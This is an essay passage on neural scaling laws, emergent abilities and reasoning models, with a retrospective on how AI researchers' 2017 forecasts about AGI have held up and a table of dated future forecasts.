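Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, had joined Ng's group at Baidu in 2014 and worked on a speech recogniser called Deep Speech 2. He was first author of the paper describing it, and Ng was one of his many co-authors. Hestness and colleagues cite the paper as an earlier case of errors falling along a power law with more data. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei recalled noticing at Baidu that the networks improved whenever he made them bigger, gave them more data or trained them for longer. At first he thought this might be true only of speech. Then he met Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the network that won the image recognition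 contest in 2012, and who told him that "the models, they just want to learn".

Both men went on to lead research at OpenAI. Amodei's story calls for some of the same caution as Wilbur Wright's, because he told it after scaling had succeeded. But the speech measurements were made at the time, and Ng is credited on them. His group was recording how existing algorithms performed with more data in the same year that he told Splinter human-level AI needed very different ones.

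Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), made the general case for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the falling price of compute. Researchers usually work as if they will always have the computer they have now, and in that case the way to do better is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But a few years later everybody has a much bigger computer, and a general method overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider, says in his notes on the essay that Sutton mainly had search and learning in mind.

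If Sutton was right, a list of missing abilities like Lee's was a poor way to judge the distance to AGI, since researchers might never have to build those abilities one by one. But Sutton's essay was about which methods had succeeded in the past, and it gave no reason to think the learning methods of 2019 were already good enough.

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a Transformer trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could also answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way, without being trained for any of these tasks. It got only 4% of one set of factual questions right. OpenAI held back the full model at first because of worries about misuse. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* reports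 that LeCun considered this decision "ridiculous" for such a modest system.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* extended to Transformers the work the Baidu team had done on older networks. Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues worked mostly at OpenAI, and Amodei guided the project. They trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least a few others had approved of.

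They measured error by how surprised a model is by the real text. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*. A model that was certain and right scores 0, and one that gave the right token a 5% chance scores about 3. The average over many tokens is called the loss. For a model of *N* parameters with plenty of data and training, they found:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

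Here N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion, which depends on how the text is divided into tokens. The loss is proportional to N to the power −0.076, so ten times the parameters would multiply it by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of about 16%. A loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.5, and the probability the model typically gives to the right token would rise from 5% to 8%.

The returns from scaling diminish quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each doubling lowers the loss by only a few percent. Under the law for model size, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Under a similar law for compute, with an exponent of 0.05, it would take about a million times as much compute. Scaling looks less hopeless given how fast spending was growing and how valuable a small fall in loss turned out to be.

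The shape of the network made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss depended mainly on the total number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and the trends held over up to seven orders of magnitude. A company could fit the trend on cheap models and estimate an expensive model's loss before paying to train it, but nobody had a comparable way to predict progress past LeCun's brick walls.

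Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and they called some of them "especially mysterious". *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason for the power law as an open question, so nobody can derive where it should stop. The laws Kaplan and colleagues found also contradicted each other if extended far enough. They recommended putting most of any new compute into bigger models and only a little into more data, but at some point the loss they predicted from compute would drop below what so little data could support. They put this point at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. They suggested that a Transformer might by then have extracted everything reliable that text contains. GPT-3 used a third of that amount four months later, and Google's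 PaLM passed it in 2022, but progress in language models did not stop.

### Abilities nobody programmed

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger models are better at picking up a task from the prompt, the text a user gives the model. GPT-2 had shown a faint ability to do this, and they thought the ability might grow with size, since loss was falling smoothly as models got larger. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Kaplan's law for model size implies that the loss falls by about 42% from the smallest model to the largest.

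They then gave each model tasks in three ways: with only an instruction, with one worked example, or with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. A prompt might contain a few dozen English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence for the model to translate. The team never adjusted the weights for a task, so anything the model picked up came from the prompt.

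GPT-3 got 64% of a set of trivia questions right with only an instruction, 68% with one example and 71% with many. The last score beat systems trained specifically for the task. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, use an invented word correctly after seeing its definition, and do three-digit arithmetic. Across 42 tests, scores rose steadily with model size, and faster when the prompt included examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

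In 2016, the White House's council wrote that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, but GPT-3 could later take on a new task with only a new paragraph of instructions.

Predicting words produces arithmetic because the training text contains sums, and a model can keep predicting what follows "347 + 285 =" in sums it has never seen only by working out the answer. Similarly, a model that expects "suitcase" rather than "trophy" after "She couldn't fit the trophy into the suitcase, so she bought a bigger" has captured something about objects and sizes. Simple patterns, such as spelling and common phrases, give the largest gains early in training. After that, the loss can fall further only if the model learns rarer and harder things that nobody chose for it, including facts, grammar in other languages and steps of reasoning.

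Nobody could have predicted the list from the scaling law, either. The loss is an average over all text, and arithmetic is such a small part of text that two models with nearly the same loss could differ completely at it. A skill that takes several steps can also appear suddenly while accuracy on each step improves slowly. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task correctly 3% of the time. At 90% per step the figure is 35%, and at 98% it is 82%. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this before GPT-3 existed. They quoted the physicists' saying that "more is different", and compared the loss to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't show the inventions behind it.

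*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop were also surprised that such abilities came merely from making the model and its training data larger. Several of them expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

GPT-3 did badly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another and on some tests of reading comprehension. Parts of a few tests had also leaked into its training text, although Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference to most scores. They left open whether the model was learning a new task from the prompt or recognising one from its training. The same question would arise for a person who had read most of the internet, because few tasks would be new to them.

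### A correction to the recipe

For two years, companies followed Kaplan's advice and trained bigger models on much the same amount of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens to find which size did best for each compute budget. In three separate analyses, they concluded that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion. For ten times the compute, Kaplan recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the data, while they recommended about 3.2 times as much of each.

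Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they used the same schedule for every training run. The schedule sets how quickly the adjustments to the model's weights shrink during training, so the loss measured partway through a long run was higher than it would have been at the end of a run planned to stop there. Most of their models had also been very small.

DeepMind tested the prediction against its model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

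Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote the loss as a sum of three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data, *D*, grows. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. Scaling therefore can't push the loss below *E*, but the formula doesn't measure how capable a model close to that limit would be.

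The text could run out first. LeCun estimates that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio 30 trillion tokens would suit a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or 900 times as many as GPT-3. At the growth rates Alexander reports, companies had that much compute by 2026. Scaling much further required another source of training data or another kind of training.

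### Learning by practice

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained partly by reinforcement learning. The method starts with an ordinary language model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning for a problem, such as one from a mathematics competition. A program checks the final answer, and if it is right, training makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that led to it. This is repeated over a great many problems, and nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy.

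OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's scores rose with both the amount of practice and the time it spent on each problem, which gave researchers two more quantities to scale. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method for training such a model in *DeepSeek-R1*. One version of its model, trained without any human examples of reasoning, improved from about 16% to 71% on the same competition.

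The development of o1 supports both sides of the argument about missing ideas. Scaling up the earlier training method would not obviously have produced it, so the sceptics were right that something more was needed. But researchers met that need by applying a decades-old technique to a model that had become good enough to benefit from it. The technique worked best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and no program can check whether a legal strategy was wise.

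### Scores on hard tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a test called ARC to detect systems that rely on memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet thinks LLMs are a dead end for AGI. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports him as saying that OpenAI set progress back by five to ten years by drawing money and attention away from other approaches.

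In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles. That December, o3, the successor to o1, solved 76% within the organisers' spending limit, and The Decoder reports that some people called it a baby AGI. Afifi-Sabet's claim that no language model has come close to the mark on ARC is out of date. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released a third and much harder version that puts the solver in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored about 0.5% at launch. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7%.

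The same model scored 99.9% when it ran in different software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The result therefore depends partly on the surrounding software, and the lower score is fairer for comparing companies. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Scores on the test rose from 0.5% to over 60% in six months, so the test is weak evidence of a permanent barrier. It also measures performance only on tasks with clear goals and a definite end.

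METR tried to measure something closer to work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on software and research tasks lasting from a few seconds to many hours, then found the length of task that each AI model completes half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was around 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025. Newer models manage longer tasks. But an employee who succeeds half the time is not much use, and when METR required 80% success, the models managed tasks only about a fifth as long. The tasks were also tidier than most jobs, with written instructions and results that a program could score.

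### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun has the most developed argument that scaling will not lead to human-level AI. He left Meta to build a different kind of system at his own company, AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026.

LeCun set out his reasons at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said an intelligent system has to understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason and plan, and that LLMs could do these only in a very primitive way if at all. LLMs could pass the bar exam, he said, but no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours as a teenager can, or clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as a ten-year-old can. He also argued that people answering a difficult question decide what they want to say before they choose the words, while an LLM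 just produces one token after another, which he compared to answering while your mind is on something else.

Reasoning models have weakened the last point. Before answering, a model like o1 writes pages of working in which it abandons approaches that fail and tries others. It still produces one token at a time, but some of those tokens now serve as something like a draft. Fridman had already raised a version of this objection when he asked whether a good enough model of the world could produce deep answers even one token at a time. LeCun replied that this assumes the systems have such a model.

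He doubts that they can get one from text. To support this, he estimated in 2024 that an LLM trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerve, fifty times as much. The child's total assumes 16,000 waking hours at 20 megabytes a second.

LeCun repeated the argument in an interview in late November 2026, with different numbers. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews, gives the model's training text as 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. The child is now estimated to receive 2 megabytes a second, which over 16,000 hours also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun's estimate of the text had grown about fivefold and his estimate of the optic nerve had shrunk tenfold, so the child's advantage had disappeared. He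 concluded from both versions that text alone will never be enough.

If the quantities are equal, the conclusion has to rest on a difference in kind between text and sight. LeCun believes there is one. He told Fridman that most of what people know comes from dealing with the physical world, and that language is a very rough description of it. Fridman suggested that text might be richer per byte, because people have already compressed what they know into it. People who are blind from birth also receive almost nothing through the optic nerve, yet become just as intelligent as anyone else. Because they still touch things and move around, their case is stronger evidence against the comparison of data quantities than against the idea that a mind needs contact with a world.

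Many current models train on pictures and sound as well as text, so the claim about text alone doesn't cover them. In 2024, LeCun called such additions hacks. He said his laboratory had spent ten years trying to train systems to predict video and had essentially failed, because no system can predict details such as the texture of a carpet that the camera hasn't reached yet.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It takes two copies of a picture or video, one complete and one with parts missing or altered. An encoder turns each copy into a summary, and the system learns to predict the complete copy's summary from the other one. It can then leave out details like the carpet and keep what matters. Such a system might be able to plan by taking a summary of the world now and an action, and predicting a summary of the world afterwards.

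So LeCun no longer makes quite the argument he made in 2017. He now has his own path and says that most of the industry is on the wrong one. The 76% of AAAI's respondents who doubted that scaling would reach AGI held a similar view of current methods. That view doesn't imply a date for AGI, because money and people can move quickly between approaches. LeCun now says that AGI is not even decades away, according to The Decoder. Others in the industry don't expect to need a different approach. In late November 2026 the head of AI at Meta, LeCun's former employer, warned that AI would surpass human intelligence in little more than a year, and Musk made a similar forecast, as CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI* reports.

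### Learning on the job and reliability

Sutton surprised some admirers of "The Bitter Lesson" by turning against LLMs. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he said that they learn to imitate what people have written, without having a goal of their own or finding out what happens when they act. An LLM stops learning when its training ends, while an animal learns all its life from the results of what it does. He also thought LLMs depend heavily on human knowledge, in the form of text, so his own lesson might count against them once other systems could learn from experience on a larger scale.

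Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led work on self-driving cars at Tesla, made the same complaint to Patel a month later. He said you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. A new employee who forgot everything overnight would never become good at the job, however clever they were.

GPT-3 had shown that a model can get around this by learning from what is in its prompt. Developers now give models far longer prompts and let them keep written notes, but only the notes survive when the conversation ends. Nobody knows whether good notes are enough, or whether AGI needs weights that keep changing as it works. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC test suggests that better ways of managing what a model keeps in its prompt can do much to compensate for fixed weights, at least over the length of a game.

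Karpathy's other worry was reliability. At Tesla he had found that a system that works 90% of the time is good enough for a demonstration, but that getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and getting to 99.9% takes about as much again. The problem is worse for long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that the system never notices its own errors, so it underestimates models that check their work, though a model that checks badly will do little better.

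Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, had questioned the scaling laws in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He argued that they describe how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that they are observations that may stop holding. Kaplan and colleagues had made both points about their own work. Marcus was right that nobody could guarantee the next improvement, but he also forecast a stall in his title, and the models that followed were much more capable than those of 2022. His case on reliability is stronger, because models still produce confident-sounding falsehoods.

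Sutskever seems to have moved some way towards the critics, and now sees a need for new ideas. The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying that Sutskever was "famously a believer" in reaching AGI by scaling up text models "and now apparently not anymore". Because Sutskever believed in scaling early on, his change of mind is better evidence that new ideas are needed than another sceptic's opinion would be.

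### Machines that look for the missing step

If an idea is missing, AI systems might help find it. Cotra relied on this possibility in 2022 when she decided that automating most AI research would be enough for transformative AI. This is a problem for the revived no-path argument even if LeCun is right about everything else, because an LLM that could never become AGI might still write the code, run the experiments and discover that something like JEPA works.

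Scaling laws make this more plausible, because they give a machine a measurable target. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues pointed out that a design that does better on a small amount of data will probably keep its lead on a large amount. They suggested that people "or DL systems" could therefore test new designs on small amounts of data, then scale up the best ones. They had also looked for changes that would make the scaling lines steeper and found none, so small trials may mostly turn up modest gains.

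Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works in much this way. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores them, and the system builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that Google uses to train its Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%, so a model helped slightly to train its successors. Both improvements were possible because a computer can count multiplications and time a program. Somebody would have to devise a test for an idea about how a mind should remember things before AlphaEvolve could work on it.

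Some researchers think that language models lack what this would take. 杨 mentions a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that LLMs can't replace human genius because they don't make creative leaps. Zahavy thinks they would need to gain some physical intuition by running simulations in virtual worlds before writing down equations or code. But progress in AI has not always needed genius. The correction that produced Chinchilla came from carefully training 400 models and noticing a badly chosen schedule, which is the sort of work an AI assistant might do well.

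The companies' own measures of how much AI speeds up their research are hard to interpret. Anthropic, the company Amodei now runs, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used its model Claude in about 60% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

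Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% is no guide to their effect on programmers now. But people who were wrong about the direction of the effect on their own work could easily be wrong about its size, and a company that sells the tool has a reason to believe the higher figure. Faster programming also speeds up research only to the extent that programming was slowing it down. A team that has to wait a month for a large training run will still wait a month if an AI writes the code in an afternoon.

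## How the leaders' claims and dates held up

Nobody can yet say whether AGI was decades away in 2017, because two decades haven't passed. But the leaders also gave examples of what machines could not do, and we can check those now. Most accurately described the systems of the time, so the useful question is how long each one stayed true.

### A page of code

Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program understood a page of code as well as a student does after a month of a first programming course. Such a student can follow a loop, work out what a short program prints and find a simple mistake. Brooks's description was out of date by early 2022, when James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave typical first-year exam questions to Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, and it wrote better answers than most of the students.

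He has since described the change from his own experience in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He first used ChatGPT to help move old software to a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions that relied on functions which didn't exist, and apologised when he asked to see their documentation. He thinks newer coding assistants mostly avoid this problem, and he calls this "real progress" in a narrow field. LeCun made a similar concession in February 2026, when he said that LLMs mostly retrieve information but seem to do more in writing code and perhaps in some mathematics, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). Ng now says that AI is "really good at writing code", as NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There* reports. Agreement among three sceptics that AI has become useful for coding is better evidence than a company's praise for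 its own product.

Brooks used the example to show how far machines were from rewriting their own programs, and for that purpose it matters more whether the models' code works than whether they understand it. He could still say that they don't understand it. His 2017 essay warned readers not to infer a machine's general competence from its performance on one task, as they would a person's.

### Translation

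Ng told Splinter that systems translating between English and Chinese were far worse than people who had read a fraction as much. In March 2018 Microsoft announced a system that, by its own tests, matched human translators on Chinese news stories. That claim was too generous, because when Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to compare the machine's work with a person's, they preferred the human version of whole articles, though they had no clear preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences. So three years after the interview, machine translation of news stories was no longer "far worse" than human translation, but it still wasn't as good.

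The other half of Ng's remark, that people learn by a very different algorithm, was probably right, since language models are still trained on vastly more text than any person reads. But he was explaining why human-level AI needed new ideas, and in translation machines closed much of the gap with people while still learning far less efficiently.

### Pronoun puzzles and dishwashers

One of the panellists in Yudkowsky's story was confident that no program would reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas within two years. Yudkowsky told the story in October 2017, when the forecast had about a year left. The panellist was right by a clear margin. In February 2019, a few months after the forecast expired, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 had scored 70.7% on the standard set of 273 puzzles, up from a previous record of 63.7%. The forecast would have failed if it had covered three years, because Keisuke Sakaguchi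 and colleagues had a model that scored 90.1% by November 2019.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Sakaguchi's group had also collected tens of thousands of new puzzles and removed those that a program could solve from word associations alone. On the new set, the best model scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. The group warned that researchers might have been overestimating how much common sense their machines had.

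The other panellist said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes without breaking any. That prediction was also correct for the two years it covered, and it has held up much better since. In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks writes that humanoid robots in promotional videos mostly pinch objects, painfully slowly, and that the companies' plans for private homes all involve a person operating the robot remotely. Suction grippers have become much better at picking things out of a jumbled pile, but robot hands with fingers have hardly improved.

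According to The Decoder, LeCun thinks household robots are missing mainly because AI is not intelligent enough, rather than because of the robotics. If he is right, machines' continued inability to do the dishes is evidence that they lack intelligence, even though a system could have AGI without having hands.

### An assistant like Samantha

LeCun said on the AI Podcast in 2019 that the assistant in the film *Her* was "still way out of reach". In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated an assistant that spoke in a lifelike voice and let people interrupt it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her".

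On 1 January 2018 Brooks predicted a conversational agent that would carry long-term context and would not easily fall into repeated patterns. He expected it in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and in products in 2025. At the start of 2024 he counted half of this as done, because people could talk aloud to ChatGPT and it didn't repeat itself in recognisable ways. But its only updatable memory was the text of the current conversation. Two years later he wrote "I was too optimistic". He thought an LLM would need a separate memory for particular past events, and probably continual changes to the model itself.

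Samantha gets to know her user over months and changes as she does so. Conversation turned out to be easier to build than that, which few people would have guessed in 2019. LeCun's remark is now out of date about her voice and conversation but still fair about her other abilities.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks's prediction about the agent was one entry in a long table of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He has promised to score them every year until 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He dated many of them "no earlier than" a given year and some "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. In 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

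Brooks gives himself a "no and yes" on predicting LLMs. In 2018 he predicted that AI's next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work researchers had already published. LLMs became the big thing in 2023, and they grew out of the 2017 paper on the Transformer. But Brooks did not foresee that it would be LLMs, and at the start of 2023 he was still guessing that it might be a combination of neural networks and explicit rules. He had estimated how fast new ideas spread, and he admits that he was lucky with the year.

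In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), written in the middle of the year, he marked two more robot predictions as correct 18 months early. He had said that no robot would help elderly people with a range of physical tasks before 2028, and that none would routinely carry parcels from a van to inside the front door before then. Seven of his AI predictions remain open. Three of these are the closest he comes to a forecast of AGI:

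- an AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse, no earlier than 2030
- a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, no earlier than 2048
- a robot that understands that people exist in the way a six-year-old does, not before 2050

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the thing arrives early. Brooks's entry on the care robot counts as correct, even though he says the robot is really much further off than 2028. His good marks therefore show that he was not too pessimistic about cars and robots in those years, when many readers thought he was. The table has little about reading, writing or programming, where machines improved fastest, and it omits his remark about the page of code, so it is better evidence of his judgement about cars and robots than about AI that does those tasks.

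Brooks also has a rule for near misses, which he calls "hemming and hawing". If something resembling what he predicted arrives early but isn't what people had promised, he still claims to have been right. His example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which ask remote staff for advice when they are stuck. He is right that hidden human help matters, and outsiders can check for it. But a forecaster who decides for himself what people had promised can always claim to have been right. To his credit, Brooks relaxed the rule when he scored his prediction about taxi services in 50 American cities. He agreed to count services like Waymo's, which made it easier to prove him wrong.

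According to the scorecard, he also nearly predicted the date when bitcoin would fall to $200. This was at the end of 2017, when it was trading at around $14,000. He left the prediction out because the price at the time made no sense to him, so a future price might not either. The same caution would apply to predicting a date for AGI.

### Who changed their minds

Lee changed his mind more than any other sceptic. He wrote in 2018 that AGI was decades away, and in 2020 he still said "many decades". By 2023 he thought that "by some measures, we've already achieved it" and that by others it was "within grasp", as he told TIME. He had expected AGI to need a series of breakthroughs, and LLMs seemed to supply several of the missing abilities at once. He had also just founded 01.AI to build LLMs, which gave him a reason to sound excited. He gave up both the premise and the date, though "by some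 measures" is vague.

LeCun's predictions are harder to track because interviewers kept asking him about different things. In the 2017 speech in which he put human-level machines decades away, he also said, in a remark quoted by OODA Loop, that no secretive company would solve the problem within five years. Those five years ended in 2022, and he was right. OODA Loop also reports that, at a tenth-anniversary event for Meta's AI research laboratory, he again predicted a wait of decades, this time for machines with common sense and some semblance of sentience. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"* reports that he expects intelligence like a cat's or a dog's first.

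LeCun's best-known change of date came at a Johns Hopkins panel, after OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024. The Decoder reported that he thought AGI was still several years away, but not decades or centuries. This is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of his exact view. In February 2026 an interviewer in India asked him whether people were on the way to creating the smartest mind humanity had ever known, and whether it would happen in their lifetime. "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine," answered LeCun, then 65, according to Digital Watch's transcript. A mind that surpasses everyone is a higher bar than AGI, so the two answers may be consistent.

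His view of the path to AGI has changed more clearly than his predicted date. He still says that the field is "missing something big", but where he once described a row of hidden mountains, he now expects continuous progress, and he rejects the idea that anyone will discover a single secret of human-level intelligence. He also notes that whenever researchers have found a new way to build AI, somebody has promised that a computer would be the smartest thing on the planet within ten years. This argument from past failures doesn't depend on whether anyone knows a path.

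Ng has become more definite about timing. In 2015 he declined to give a date for human-level AI. In February 2026 he said that "we are closer than before, yet many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, including learning to drive a truck or writing a doctoral thesis. The AI Corner (2026), a newsletter that summarised another of his interviews, adds that the system would have to learn to drive in tens of minutes, on unfamiliar rainforest terrain. Ng thinks there are many such tasks and that getting through them will take decades. He hasn't explained why it couldn't go faster, and Lee's 2020 version of the argument didn't either. Ng's view of the danger hasn't changed. He called warnings of extinction science fiction in September 2026, as he had at a US Senate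 forum in 2023, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

Floridi has also kept his position. He argued in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT can act successfully without any intelligence, so test scores are unlikely to change his mind.

LeCun's two co-authors on the 2015 review of deep learning moved the other way. In May 2023, after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He now put it at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. In 2017 he had held something like the no-path premise. He told Axios then that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, and that researchers might have to start again. By 2023 he thought backpropagation might be a better learning method than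 the brain's, because language models held far more knowledge than any one person with far fewer connections than a brain, and thousands of copies could share whatever each of them learned. Ng had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from machine translation in 2015.

Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it might now be only a few years away. ChatGPT's command of language had surprised him. He had argued since at least 2019 that deep learning was good at something like intuition but poor at deliberate reasoning, and he still thought part of that reasoning ability was missing. He therefore still accepted much of the premise that no known research path leads to AGI, but no longer concluded from it that AGI was far off. We know both men's earlier estimates, like Wilbur Wright's fifty years,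 mainly from their own later accounts.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was never a sceptic, but he too expects AGI soon while saying that it may need new ideas. In January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade and said that it might need "one or two more breakthroughs", according to Fortune (2026). His list of what is missing includes continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning, and is much like LeCun's and Lee's. By the autumn he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. His date moved several years in less than one year, so it could easily move back. He has also admitted that he expresses some of this urgently to make governments pay attention.

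| Person | Earlier view | Later view | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee | Many decades (2020) | Here by some measures, close by others (2023) | Premise and date |
| LeCun | Decades (2017), unknown (2019) | Several years (about 2025), and possibly not in his lifetime for a mind that surpasses everyone (2026) | Much of the premise, and perhaps the date |
| Ng | No date (2015) | Many decades (2026) | He has added a date |
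| Brooks | Much later than pundits claimed (2017) | A six-year-old's understanding of people not before 2050 (2018, still open in 2026) | Nothing |
| Floridi | No date (2016) | No date (2023) | Nothing |
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more | 5 to 20 years (2023) | Premise and date |
| Bengio | Decades or centuries | Possibly a few years (2023) | Inference and date |

We would learn little from counting how many people moved each way, because famous researchers are much more likely to make news when they change their minds, so their reasons are more informative. Lee, Hinton and Bengio all responded to what language models could do. Brooks and LeCun, who have moved less, mostly point to what robots still can't do.

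### Judging a forecast before its date

By December 2026, people still disagreed about whether AGI existed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in March that it did. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term because nobody can define or measure it, and that others think companies like it for that reason. The 2017 claim that AGI was "decades" away has not yet been refuted under any demanding definition of the term.

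The claim that AGI is far off hasn't been confirmed, and the years that have passed without AGI are weak evidence for it. Suppose that in 2017 one person gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and another gave it 2%. The first person thought nine years without AGI were 85% likely, and the second thought they were 98% likely. Since both expected those years to pass without AGI, somebody who had trusted them equally should now trust the second only slightly more, at 54% to 46%.

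It is fair to wait for a forecast's date before calling it right or wrong, but to test its reasons as soon as possible. Brooks's page of code and the White House council's remark that each application needed its own methods were reasons to expect a long wait, but within about five years neither described AI any longer. The dates they supported may still prove right, but anyone who repeats them now needs other reasons, such as unreliable models, a lack of lasting memory or slow progress in robotics.

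The rule requires a date, so "decades" has to mean at least 20 years. In the table, "many decades" means at least 30 years, which favors anyone who predicts an early arrival.

| Forecast | When its date passes | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, January 2026: AGI this year | End of 2026 | No AGI by then |
| Marcus: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | AGI by then |
| Hassabis, 2026: AGI in 2028 or 2029 | End of 2029 | No AGI by then |
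| Holdren and Smith, 2016: very unlikely within 20 years | October 2036 | AGI by then would count heavily against it |
| LeCun, 2017: decades | April 2037 | AGI by then |
| Lee, 2020: many decades | 2050 | AGI by then |
| Ng, 2026: many decades | 2056 | AGI by then |

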